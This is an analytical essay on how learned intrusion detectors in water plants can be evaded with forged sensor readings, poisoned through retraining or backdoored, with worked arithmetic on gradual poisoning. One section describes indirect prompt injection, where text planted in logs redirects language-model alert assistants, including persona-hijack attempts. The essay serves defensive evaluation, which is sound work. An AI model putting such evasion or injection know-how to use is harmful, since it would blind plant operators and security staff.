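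The trial shows that an attacker can forge readings as fast as a plant records them. The black-box method needed about 5 milliseconds per set of readings, and the testbed recorded a set every ten seconds. The white-box method was slower, averaging 0.60 seconds on the recorded WADI data, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Those readings arrived every second, so a fair number of its forgeries would probably have been late.

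The trial didn't test whether an attacker could deliver the forgeries, because Erba and colleagues simulated the changes to the sensor values instead of intercepting messages on the network. Their attacker also controlled every reading, so the trial adds no evidence about the attacker with one PLC.

Four of the same researchers later looked more closely at how an attacker would deliver false readings. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024) simulated the C-Town water network together with an emulated computer network, where the attacker has to intercept and rewrite actual protocol messages. They reran the unconstrained black-box attack against the same type of detector.

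| Physical attack | Recall without concealment | Recall with black-box concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Drain a tank by switching off its pumps | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Drain the same tank by forging its level to a PLC | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Overflow a tank by holding a valve open | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Brief attempt to overflow another tank | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On edited recordings, the same method had cut recall from 0.60 to 0.14. In the emulation, the detector still caught most samples of the attacks it had been good at catching, even though the simulated plant helped the attacker by pausing until the forged values were ready. The dataset, the detector's tuning and the number of variables had also changed, so the network may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 2020 figures as a forecast for a real plant.

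When the attacker in the emulation replayed whole packets for several readings at once, the protocol software reported errors and some readings froze at old values. An edited recording could not have shown this effect. In the valve attack, it lowered recall from 0.25 to 0.05, accidentally hiding the attack better than the deliberate forgery had. The effect may be specific to one software library, and a network-level detector could notice the errors.

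### Detectors that predict the next reading

The hidden tank overflow in the short 2019 paper by Zizzo and colleagues happened in the first stage of SWaT, which has a tank, an inlet valve and two pumps. An LSTM detector predicted the next flow and level readings and added up its errors over time. The attacker left both sensors alone and falsified the reported states of the valve and pumps, so that the rising level looked like a normal result of those states. The error jumped as soon as the reported states returned to their true values. An attacker who wants to stay hidden afterwards would have to keep falsifying data until the plant is back to normal.

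In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to all of SWaT. The recordings contain 36 attacks, which they count as 34 because two pairs ran back to back. Their detector has a separate threshold for each reading, so averaging can't hide a large error on one sensor. Their measure of success is also stricter than recall, because they count an attack as hidden only if no alarm sounds at any point during it.

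| | 12 continuous readings | 26 readings, including valve and pump states |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that the forgery hid | 23 | 27 |
| Readings forged, on average | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Most readings forged for one attack | 10 | 16 |
| Still hidden from a newly trained detector | 18 | 15 |

The number of forged readings needed varied widely around the averages. With the 12 continuous readings, 17 of the 23 hidden attacks needed one or two forged readings, while the other six needed five to ten. Attacks that had disturbed many sensors were generally harder to hide.

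In one attack, a falsely high level reading makes the plant drain a tank, and readings from four sensors trigger the detector's alarm. Forging the level reading sent to the detector was enough to stop all four from triggering it. The forged level moved the model's flow prediction close to the true flow reading, which hid the anomaly without falsifying the flow sensor's readings. To do this, an attacker who controls the network link would also need some knowledge of how the model reacts.

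Replay did much worse. With all 26 readings monitored, it required 10.26 forged readings on average and failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could forge only the continuous readings and not the reported valve and pump states, replay worked in two cases.

These results depend on an attacker who knows the detector and can predict how the plant will respond throughout the attack, apart from random sensor noise. Zizzo and colleagues took the plant's responses from the recording of the attack itself. They started forging readings up to 400 seconds before the attack began, which an attacker could do only with a good idea of what would happen. They acknowledge that such a model of the plant is a significant requirement but say the field accepts it.

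Erba, Murillo and colleagues disagree, because a model of the plant in normal operation is unlikely to predict how it behaves during an attack. They also object to the Cardiff experiment, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on attack data, because collecting those data in the target plant would set off the detector. They find a particular obstacle to every method they review except replay and their own three earlier methods. But they did test one of their own methods over a network and reported how much weaker it was.

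The objection about foresight applies less to ten of the 23 hidden attacks. For these, Zizzo and colleagues used a simpler method that sends the detector's own predictions back to it as if they were real readings. This requires a copy of the detector's model but no model of the plant. They still used the recording to choose which sensors to forge, so the attacker had some help even in these cases.

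The last row of the table covers a setting that the paper calls black-box, although the attacker knows the training data, the network's design and how the defender sets the thresholds. With all 26 readings monitored, a second detector built to the same design caught 12 of the 27 attacks that had been hidden from the first. This suggests that concealment tuned to one copy of a model is unreliable against another. An operator who retrains the detector might expose an attacker who has only an old copy.

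### Newer detectors on the same data

Later papers that use these datasets have mostly proposed new detectors. *PIA* (2026) tests one on the original BATADAL data, where most attacks hide their effects with replayed or shifted readings. A detector that does well on this data can handle some concealment. But the organisers created that concealment years earlier, and nobody adapted it to the new detector, whereas the attackers in the 2019 and 2020 experiments adapted theirs to the detectors they faced.

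Detecting attacks also remains difficult when the attacker doesn't try to deceive the model. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT but only 0.615 on WADI, which was still the best WADI score among the methods it compared. It attributes the low score partly to three attacks whose changes are smaller than the normal noise in the process. An attacker who keeps changes that small may avoid detection without deceiving the model.

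*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attacker who uses a model of the plant to remove the attack's expected effect from the readings. Its 10,201 simulations vary the strength of the attack and the errors in the attacker's model. The paper finds that PASAD, a detector that looks for changes in the structure of a signal, detects gradual deviations that a running sum of errors often misses at first.

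### What the attacker could already do

All the attackers that Erba and colleagues consider can forge messages between a PLC and the SCADA server before they do anything to the model, so they could mislead the operators even in a plant without a learned detector.

If the attacker can forge every reading, replay also evades the detector. It did at least as well as both other methods on each dataset, so knowledge of machine learning gave this attacker no added advantage.

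The results are different for an attacker who controls one PLC. Fooling the model made a large difference on WADI and almost none on BATADAL. On WADI, recall was 0.64 under replay. The white-box forgery hid 52 more of every 100 attack samples than replay did, and the black-box forgery hid 28 more, or 19 more if the attacker could read only that PLC. On BATADAL the corresponding gains over replay were 2, 2 and −3. Replay is also only one of the forgeries that require no understanding of the model. The frozen readings in the emulated network suggest that others may sometimes work better, in which case these gains overstate what adversarial machine learning contributes.

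Some attacks need more than one false value for the same sensor. Mustafa and colleagues describe an attack on SWaT that aims to overflow a tank by falsifying its level reading and switching off a pump. The PLC must receive a low level, or it will close the inlet valve, while the detector must receive a level that fits the other readings. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* notes that an earlier attack on autoencoders in water distribution used separate false values for the PLC and the detector for this reason. An attacker who commands the valve to open needs only the false value for the detector.

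What an attacker can hide depends heavily on whether they can send different readings to the PLC and the detector. Zizzo and colleagues report that Kravchik and Shabtai studied an attacker who sent the same false readings to both, so the readings had to cause the physical damage while looking normal. Even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future behavior, that attacker found no effective forgery. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) objects, apparently about the same work, that the detector looked robust only because the researchers had limited what the attacker could do.

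The right attacker to assume depends on how the plant is wired. Someone on the link between PLC 1 and the SCADA server can give the detector a different reading from the one PLC 1 has, so the objection is fair for a detector that uses SCADA data. Someone who tampers with the level sensor gives PLC 1 and the detector the same false value. An operator can guard against the first attack by giving the detector the readings that the PLC acts on.

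Erba and colleagues also assume that the SCADA server only monitors passively. A server that briefly stopped a pump to check whether the flow reading changed might expose a forgery, though the test would disrupt the process somewhat.

They say that fully authenticated sensor signals would eventually prevent the attack at the process level, but would burden normal operation. The authentication would have to start at the sensor, because an attacker who had taken over PLC 1 could use its keys to sign false readings. They point out that an attacker could also falsify the same readings on the historian or on the machine that runs the detector, so the authentication would have to last until the detector uses the data.

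## What else does a learned detector expose?

An attacker who forges readings or packets targets a detector that has already been trained and installed. To give the small water plant that detector, someone has to record readings, train a model on them and install it, then retrain it later. Each step gives an attacker something to steal or corrupt. A detector that uses hand-written rules has some of the same openings, because engineers have to write, install and revise the rules.

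### The recorded readings

To train a process-level detector, the water company copies weeks or months of readings out of the historian. CISA warns that attackers can use such centralised data to achieve a "more targeted engineering impact". The readings show how fast the raw-water tank fills, at what level PLC 1 closes the inlet valve and when the town uses the most water. Someone who wants to flood the pump room could use them to work out when to strike and how long the flooding would take, without touching the detector.

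*Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) also describes historians as particularly valuable for modelling a plant and designing stealthy attacks. It is harder to show that real intruders use historian data this way. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* cites incidents, including one at South Staffordshire Water, in which attackers spent time in the network before acting, but concedes that this doesn't prove they were modelling the plant.

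Dragos, an industrial security company, has more direct evidence. It reported in February 2026 that a group it calls VOLTZITE had taken configuration files and alarm data to find out which conditions would make a process shut down. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, attackers with this kind of information no longer need to guess how a process behaves.

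VOLTZITE accessed these files through the software on engineering workstations. A plant has those workstations, and a historian, with or without a learned detector. The detector adds copies of the data, perhaps on an analyst's laptop or a vendor's server, where the plant's own protections don't apply. The model itself may be a partial copy. CISA classes readings such as pressures and flow rates as short-lived data, but notes that a model trained on them may preserve them in statistical form for longer. Written rules also reveal process knowledge, and more conveniently, because a thief can read the tank's upper limit directly.

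*Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes that defenders slightly alter the readings in a decoy plant, so that anyone who steals the data and trains a model on it gets a bad model. The method isn't meant for working plants, where the alterations could disturb the process.

### Attacks in the training data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the harm to eleven detectors trained on SWaT data when the "normal" recording contains attack data. They added 1% to 10% attack samples to the normal training data, or added noise to the same share of normal samples. Contamination like this can happen by accident, for instance when an engineer exports the wrong hours from the historian or nobody labels an attack. An intruder who can write to the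 historian could also cause it deliberately.

The table shows six of the eleven detectors.

| Detector | What it measures | F1 with clean training data | F1 in the worst test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 time steps | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How densely training samples surround the new one | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one time step | 0.87 | 0.57 |
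| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training sample | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Principal component analysis | Error after a simple linear compression | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the sample | 0.73 | 0.73 |

For most of these detectors, about 12% of the test samples belong to attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.22. Local outlier factor and nearest neighbours ended up no better than that. Even 1% of randomly chosen attack samples cut the F1 of nearest neighbours to 0.34 and that of the LSTM autoencoder to 0.44. Detectors that summarise the whole recording, such as principal component analysis, hardly changed.

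The collapse would probably be less severe in a plant. Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random for all the detectors except the LSTM autoencoder, so neighbouring seconds of one attack could end up in both the training and the test data. A nearest-neighbour detector that has stored one second of an attack as normal will accept the next second. The experiment shows that such a detector can miss a repeat of an attack it was trained on, but not that it would miss a different attack. An intruder who wanted to exploit this would need to know in advance which attack to put into the recording.

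Noise did little damage, but it was weak, with a standard deviation of 15% of each sensor's normal spread. Ozbek and colleagues also set every alarm threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks. A plant that had contaminated its training data without noticing would probably not have such data.

An engineer who derives a written limit from a contaminated recording can make the same mistake. This produces one wrong number, which a colleague can check against the tank's manual, whereas in a neural network the mistake is spread over thousands of parameters.

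### Vendors, updates and cloud links

If the water company buys its detector instead of training one, it receives a file of numbers, and no engineer can tell from them what the detector will accept. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied models that work normally until a certain pattern appears, then give an answer the attacker chose. They planted these backdoors through the training data and report success with 10% of it poisoned. An outsider would struggle to corrupt that much of a plant's recording, but someone inside the vendor might find it easy. The targets were fault detectors, which look for equipment failures, so the result applies to intrusion detectors only by analogy.

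Someone who tampers with a vendor's update could also delete a line from a file of written rules, but an engineer who compared the file with the previous version would notice the missing line. Comparing two versions of a neural network would show only that thousands of numbers had changed, which also happens after legitimate retraining.

The guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other partners is mostly about AI in OT generally, not detectors. It lists ten risks:

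- manipulation of data, models and software
- poor training data, along with the danger of centralising it
- model drift, the loss of accuracy as the plant changes
- decisions that nobody can explain
- alarm errors that overload operators or stop production
- difficulty in complying with regulations
- dependence on AI and the loss of manual skills
- poor compatibility with existing equipment
- added complexity
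- output too unreliable for critical decisions

Most of these can harm a plant even when nobody is attacking it. CISA warns about "new attack surfaces" and internet-exposed paths separately, in its discussion of integration. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA also mentions vendors who don't disclose which functions make outside connections, and the extra risk of adding AI to cloud-based SCADA systems.

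CISA's advice on pushing data out of the OT network also includes one-way transfer and a staging area with an audit trail for data that goes to the business network. Any remote access that remains should go through the plant's existing controlled entry points.

This advice deals with outgoing data, but a detector that runs inside the plant also needs updates. If the vendor retrains the model, someone has to bring the new version into the plant, and that route needs protection too. Running the detector in the cloud avoids this problem, because only alarms have to come back and they can go to an engineer's phone. But then the water company has to trust the vendor with a live copy of the plant's readings.

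CISA's advice on contracts addresses some of that trade-off. CISA suggests asking whether the product can run on site without a continuous connection, where the vendor hosts the models, and which software components they contain. It also says the contract should limit what the vendor may do with the plant's data and let the operator turn off AI features. The vendor should also report any sign that the AI may give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

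CISA advises operators to plan how they would bypass or replace a failed AI system and to return to conventional automation or manual control when its performance drops below a set threshold. This is simple for a detector that only raises alarms, because the pumps and valves keep running without it. A detector that blocks traffic requires more planning, since a faulty one could cut the connection between the operators and PLC 2.

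Almost all of this advice would also make sense for a rule-based detector with a vendor connection.

### A copy of the running model

Once the detector is running, an attacker may try to extract the model. Sending it test inputs might raise the alarm, so stealing a backup or breaking into the vendor seems more practical. With a copy, the attacker can test forgeries privately, like the white-box attacker of Erba and colleagues.

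But a stolen copy of a detector can go out of date. Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks from one detector, and a newly trained detector caught some of them.

An attacker can also steal a written rule set and read the exact limits, which stay valid until someone changes the rules. In that respect, a neural network that the company retrains every few months may even be less useful to steal.

### Language models that read the alerts

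Some security teams now use a language model to sort alerts and summarise logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) names Microsoft Security Copilot as one such product. But attackers can write some of the text in those logs. *LogJack* (2026) points out that when user input causes a program error, cloud systems typically record the input along with the error message. If the input is worded as an instruction, the language model may follow it, a weakness known as indirect prompt injection.

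*Poisoning the Watchtower* reports a test of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 200 log entries per condition. The model had to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Direct commands to override its instructions didn't work. The most effective attack on classification was a "persona hijack", which tries to make the model adopt a different role. Summaries were substantially more vulnerable than the other two tasks, which is a problem because an engineer may read the summary in place of the log.

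The test used office IT logs and a single model that newer ones have long surpassed, so its success rates can't be applied to a water plant today. *LogJack* covers eight models from seven providers, in agents that diagnose cloud faults and often have tools for running commands. It distinguishes agents that run a planted command word for word from those that the text only influences. This distinction matters to an operator because an assistant that can only write summaries might hide a warning, while one with tools might change a setting.

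A process-level detector receives numbers, so an attacker has little room to plant a sentence in its input. In the water plant, text might reach a language-model assistant through device names, failed logins or operators' notes. CISA places language models mainly in the business network, working on exported data, and writes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". An assistant deployed this way cannot open the inlet valve.

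The weakness is in the assistant, whatever kind of detector produces the alerts. The water company would have the same problem if the assistant read alerts from written rules, and wouldn't have it if engineers read a neural network's alarms themselves.

### Why retraining invites poisoning

Pumps wear, sensors drift and operators change their routines, so a detector may start to raise false alarms during normal operation. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, mention two recordings made at different times on the same testbed. The process had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one. Regular retraining on fresh data solves this, but it also lets anyone who can falsify that data influence what the detector treats as normal.

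Their attacker controls one sensor, for example by replacing it or by sending false data along its cable. The PLC and the detector receive the same false value. Kravchik and Shabtai had already found evasion very hard for an attacker in this position, so poisoning was the obvious next attack to try. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when the plant retrains it. The plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the false data must not raise one.

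The detector takes the largest error across all sensors at each time step and raises an alarm only if this error stays above the threshold throughout a short window. With $r_{i,k}$ as the reading from sensor $i$ at step $k$ and $v_{i,k}$ as its predicted value, the alarm sounds when

$$\min_{k}\,\max_{i}\,|r_{i,k}-v_{i,k}| > \theta.$$

Unlike the averaging rule in the earlier example, this one doesn't let small errors on other sensors dilute a large one.

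Suppose an attacker wants to report a tank level 0.6 below the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that PLC 1 keeps filling a full tank. This error would exceed a threshold of 0.2 and trigger the alarm. A level only 0.15 too low raises no alarm and goes into the next training set. If the retrained model fully adopts the false pattern, the attacker can go another 0.15 lower in the next round. After three rounds, the model predicts a level 0.45 too low, so the planned attack produces an error of only 0.15 and raises no alarm. If each retraining moved the model only half as far, because the old data still influenced it, the attacker would need six rounds.

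The attacker also needs the poisoned detector to keep accepting true readings, which this arithmetic leaves out. Otherwise, a wave of false alarms would reveal the attack. An autoencoder can accept both true readings and the attacker's false ones, since it can learn more than one pattern.

### How well did poisoning work?

Kravchik and colleagues tested seven attacks on SWaT, each based on a false tank level. They varied the number of time steps the detector examines together (the sequence length) from 2 to 30. A simple method that moves from normal readings towards the planned attack succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and sequence length, and a method that uses the model's gradients succeeded in 20. The successful attempts needed between 1 and 39 poisoning samples, each a stretch of false readings.

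The test setup helped the attacker. The detector monitored only three or four of SWaT's 51 signals for each attack, so it was less able to detect that the false level didn't fit the rest of the plant. The threshold was 0.2 for four of the attacks and 0.1 for the others, on readings scaled to a range of 1, although Kravchik and colleagues found that it could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT. Lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more false data and prevented some attacks, so a carefully tuned detector would have resisted better than the main results suggest.

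The recordings also contained only the falsified levels from the original attacks, not the true ones. Kravchik and colleagues therefore recreated the attacks by altering normal recordings. In their threat model the PLC would receive the false data, but no PLC reacted to the data in these altered recordings.

They tested three defences: lowering the threshold, using longer sequences, and running two detectors with different sequence lengths. Longer sequences reduced normal detection only slightly, with F1 falling from 0.846 for single time steps to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40. On artificial signals, an attack that needed 8 poisoning samples against one detector and 5 against the other needed 62 against both together. Delivering that many samples would take a long time, and the plant might change in the meantime.

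### Poisoning a plant that reacts

In the water plant, false readings that reach PLC 1 have physical effects from the first day. If the reported level is slightly too low, the tank overfills slightly in every cycle. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues studied this problem in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), using a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, where twenty controllers respond to the readings.

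The controllers reacted to the false data and caused abrupt changes in other signals, which set off the detector. Poisoning could also make the plant shut down before the attacker was ready. To avoid these problems, the researchers trained one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict whether it would shut down. They used 518 to 19,537 simulated cases per attack for the shutdown model. Nobody could run that many trials on a working plant, so a real attacker would need an equally good simulator.

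With this help, poisoning worked for all four attacks they tried and took 4 to 11 samples. Before the poisoning, the detector raised alerts during every attack. Afterwards it raised none during three of them, and during the fourth it raised them only just before the plant shut down, too late for operators to act. This is the strongest evidence that poisoning can work against an industrial process that responds, but the attacker had extraordinary knowledge of the process.

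The same paper tests an attacker who knows less about the detector. Poison made for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, although it reduced that network's errors by a comparable amount. Choosing an uncommon design and keeping it secret might therefore protect an operator for a while.

In tests on artificial signals, the attack carried over much better when only the training method differed. Kravchik and colleagues state that 40% of the successful attacks still worked with one alternative method and 28% with another. Their text reports 32 successes in 60 combinations, but their table lists 16 in 30. Of those 16, 13 still worked with the first method and 9 with the second, so the correct rates are 81% and 56%. The attacker therefore needs less exact knowledge than the text suggests.

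An attacker might have an easier task on the link between the PLCs and the historian, which *No Need to Know Physics* describes as a place where someone can falsify readings. False data would enter the training set from there without reaching PLC 1, so the plant wouldn't react and the attacker wouldn't need to predict its response. Kravchik and colleagues exclude this attacker because they assume that the plant physically protects that part of the network. Many of the evasion experiments assume that it doesn't, and in plants where that is true, poisoning is a greater concern than the chemical-plant results imply.

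How the company retrains also affects how much damage a corrupted example can do. Some detectors store old examples and reuse them at each update so that they can still detect earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which concerns network-level detectors, warns that one corrupted example in this store affects every later update. Retraining from scratch on a recording that an engineer has checked would limit the damage to one version of the model.

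### Which openings come from learning?

The table sorts the routes by asking whether the water company would still face them with hand-written rules.

| Route | With hand-written rules | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing stored readings | Yes, from the historian, but with fewer copies | Stored data; training adds copies |
| Contaminating the training data | Only if engineers derive rules from recordings | Learning |
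| Tampering with a vendor's update | Yes, but easier to spot | Any software; learning hides the change |
| Entering through a vendor or cloud link | Yes | Any connected software |
| Stealing the detector's logic | Yes | Any detector |
| Planting instructions in logs | Yes, if a language model reads them | The language model |
| Shifting what counts as normal through retraining | Only if software adjusts the limits automatically | Learning |

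The attack routes that learning adds all work through data and lead to a missed alarm. The vendor link could let an intruder send commands to the valves, which is more serious, but a remote maintenance connection for any other product creates the same danger.

An operator can also prevent attacks through retraining without giving up the learned detector, by keeping the model fixed until an engineer has reviewed the new recording. The review takes time, and the engineer may miss a false trend that stays within normal limits. Never retraining would avoid that risk, but the detector would raise more false alarms as the pumps and sensors aged, until the operators stopped paying attention to it.

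## Does a learned detector add a weakness that other detectors lack?

Learning gives attackers openings, but whether these make the water plant less safe depends on what the plant would have had instead of the learned detector. The alternative might be no detector, a network IDS with hand-written rules, a formula that checks the tank level against the flows, or an operator who walks past the tank twice a shift. Attackers can get around most of these too.

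### How attackers get past other detectors

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that a network IDS can't reliably predict how the machine it protects will reassemble a stream of packets. If the two reassemble it differently, the IDS may process a harmless message while the machine processes a harmful one. All four commercial products they tested were vulnerable. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), David Wagner and Paolo Soto studied a detector that stores the patterns of requests a program normally makes to its operating system. They showed how an attacker could pad an attack with harmless requests until the patterns looked normal. That detector was also fitted to data, but it used a stored table rather than a neural network.

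Detectors based on physics have a similar problem. *No Need to Know Physics* describes a 2016 study in which Urbina and colleagues examined detectors that predict each reading from earlier readings or a physical model, then compare the prediction with the reading received. The attacker in the study knows the model, the statistical test and the alarm threshold, and always keeps the test result just below the threshold. Urbina and colleagues measured how far this attacker can push the process in a given time and compared that with how often the detector raises false alarms.

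In the water plant, an engineer could write such a detector in one line: each minute, the level should change by the inflow minus the outflow. Suppose it raises an alarm when the reported change is off by more than 2 litres. An attacker who underreports the change by slightly less than that hides 100 litres in about 50 minutes. A better test adds up the errors. If $e_k$ is the error in minute $k$ and $b$ is an allowance for sensor noise, the running sum is

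$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + |e_k| - b),$$

and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 0.5 litres, an attacker who underreports by 0.5 litres a minute keeps the sum at zero, and hiding 100 litres takes 200 minutes. Urbina and colleagues found that cumulative tests of this kind limit the attacker more than tests that look at one reading at a time. They slow the attack down, which gives the operators more time to notice it in some other way, but they don't stop it.

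Attackers can also disable a detector. The Hacker News (2022) reported a flaw in Snort, an open-source, rule-based IDS that Cisco maintains. Uri Katz of the security company Claroty found it in the part of Snort that processes Modbus traffic. According to NIST's *CVE-2022-20685 Detail*, an attacker could, without logging in, make Snort hang and stop inspecting traffic with crafted Modbus traffic. Claroty's *Blinding Snort* adds that Snort would then raise no more alerts. Cisco released an update that fixes the flaw.

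This flaw was in the code that processes Modbus messages before Snort applies its rules, so nobody could have found it by reading the rules. A learned network-level detector also needs code to turn packets into features, so it could have a similar flaw. While Snort hangs, its recall is zero for every attack, however clumsy. Few of the evasion experiments on learned detectors produced a result that bad.

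### Six detectors and some crude forgeries

*Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022) compares six process-level detectors of different types. The attacker knows neither the physics of the plant nor how the detector works, and uses three simple forgeries. The first replays old readings for some of the sensors. The second replays old readings for all sensors in shuffled order, so the values jump in ways that are physically impossible for a tank. The third stops new readings from arriving, so the detector keeps using the last values it received.

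*Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) gives the full results on BATADAL. The table shows recall when the attacker controls every reading the detector uses. The last column is for the black-box forgery that Erba and colleagues had developed against neural networks.

| Detector | What it checks | No concealment | Shuffled replay | Frozen readings | Neural-network forgery |
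|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | Predicts one sensor from its own past, adds up the errors | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| PASAD | Changes in the structure of one sensor's signal | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Mined rules | If-then rules that a program extracted from normal data | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, fully connected | Reconstruction error over all readings | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
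| Autoencoder, LSTM | The same | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Autoencoder, CNN | The same | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

For every detector, at least one crude forgery worked better than the neural-network forgery. Frozen readings, which had turned up by accident in the emulated C-Town network, hid practically everything from five of the six detectors. The neural networks weren't clearly the weakest group, since they caught more than the other detectors when nobody concealed anything, and the LSTM caught the most under shuffled replay.

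With only four of the 43 readings replayed, the mined rules did much worse than the neural networks. Their recall fell from 0.47 to about 0.01, while the fully connected autoencoder in the 2020 experiments caught slightly more than before. However, Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the rule-based detector from its published description. *No Need to Know Physics* reports that the rebuilt version didn't match the original's published scores on SWaT and WADI, so the original might have held up better.

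All six detectors, including the rule-based one, were fitted to data, so the study compares neural networks with other data-driven methods and doesn't test rules that an engineer wrote. Its results do suggest that such rules would miss some frozen readings. The mined rules failed against frozen readings because nothing seemed to be happening in the plant, so few rules applied. In the water plant, the written rule "if the inlet valve is open and the transfer pump is off, the level must rise" would catch readings that froze while the valve was open and the pump off, but not readings that froze while the valve was closed.

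*No Need to Know Physics*, an earlier version of the study, includes a detector that did better. It is a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between normal and abnormal samples, and it uses readings from three simulated sensors together, each at two moments 100 time steps apart. Its recall was 1.00, and neither constant values nor random noise lowered it. Replaying all three sensors' readings lowered it to zero, but replaying two left it at 0.77. When the researchers removed the comparison over time, a constant value hid every attack. When they kept it but used only one sensor, all their forgeries worked. What a detector compares apparently matters more than whether it is a neural network, although this evidence comes from only three simulated sensors.

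### Adding a detector or replacing one

Suppose the water plant's existing detector catches 40% of attacks and a new learned detector catches 50%. The company runs both, and an attack counts as caught if either raises an alarm. If the two detectors miss attacks independently of each other, together they catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.40)(1 - 0.50) = 0.70.$$

Suppose an attacker learns to evade the learned detector, so that it catches only 5% of attacks. The pair then catches $1 - 0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.43$, or 43%, down from 70% but still above the 40% that the plant caught before it added the learned detector.

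This conclusion holds even if the two detectors aren't independent, because a second detector can't cancel an alarm from the first. The pair catches between 50% and 90% of attacks without evasion and between 40% and 45% with it, depending on how much their detections overlap.

Adding the learned detector still doesn't help the attacker in this comparison if the forged readings also fool the old detector. Suppose they cut the share the old detector catches from 40% to 10%. The pair then catches 14.5%, again assuming independence, which is more than the old detector would catch alone. Adding the learned detector would have caused the drop from 40% only if the attacker would not have forged readings without it.

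Real detectors can miss more or fewer of the same attacks than the independence assumption predicts. The learned detectors in the Cardiff experiment took Snort's alerts as part of their input, so a flaw that stopped Snort from raising alerts could also have affected them. Erba and Tippenhauer, however, built two detectors whose detections overlap very little. One predicts the tank levels from the other sensors, and the other looks for sensors whose readings vary less than usual. On the unconcealed BATADAL attacks, their recall was 0.18 and 0.46 separately, and 0.61 together. The combined recall would have been 0.56 if their detections were independent and 0.64 if they never overlapped.

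The same pair had a recall of 1.00 against frozen readings, 1.00 against shuffled replay and 0.96 against the neural-network forgery. It caught more of the attack samples when the attacker tried to hide them, because the forgeries themselves looked abnormal. But Erba and Tippenhauer designed the pair with these forgeries in mind, and nobody tried to adapt a forgery to it. Both parts were fitted to data, so the result shows the value of combining different checks, not of keeping written rules in particular.

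The outcome changes if the company replaces the old detector with the new one. Detection rises from 40% to 50% as long as nobody evades the learned detector, but falls to 5% against an attacker who does. If a share $q$ of attacks includes a successful evasion, the plant catches $0.50(1-q) + 0.05q$ of all attacks, which is below 40% when $q$ exceeds about 22%. A company might accept that risk if it expects only ordinary malware, but should not if it expects a patient attacker who has studied the plant.

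### How an extra detector can still do harm

The arithmetic so far assumes that the engineers read every alert. Suppose they did so before the purchase, but now there are so many alerts that they read only half, whichever detector raised them. The old detector then leads to a response in 20% of attacks and the learned one in 25%. Together they reach

$$1 - 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.40,$$

so the company has paid for a second detector and is no better off. Under evasion, the learned detector's share drops to 2.5%, the pair reaches only about 22%, and the plant is clearly worse off than with the old detector alone. To get back to 40% under evasion, the engineers would have to read about 93% of all alerts.

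The table compares these arrangements. In the last row, the engineers read all of the old detector's alerts and half of the learned one's.

| Arrangement | No evasion | Learned detector evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector only | 40% | 40% |
| Both, all alerts read | 70% | 43% |
| Learned detector only | 50% | 5% |
| Both, half of all alerts read | 40% | 22% |
| Both, old detector's alerts read first | 55% | about 42% |

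Reading the old detector's alerts first removes the harm, because the learned detector's alerts can't then crowd them out. Most of the loss in the fourth row comes from mixing the two alert streams. A second set of written rules that raised as many alerts would cause the same loss. An attacker can make the overload worse by triggering false alarms.

The company might also withdraw other safeguards because it trusts the model. Suppose an operator's regular walk past the tank catches 30% of attacks independently of the old detector, so that together they catch 58%. If the company cancels the walk when it installs the learned detector, detection rises to 70%, but falls to 43% when an attacker evades the new detector. Managers may think they have only added a detector, because the walk it replaced was never listed as one.

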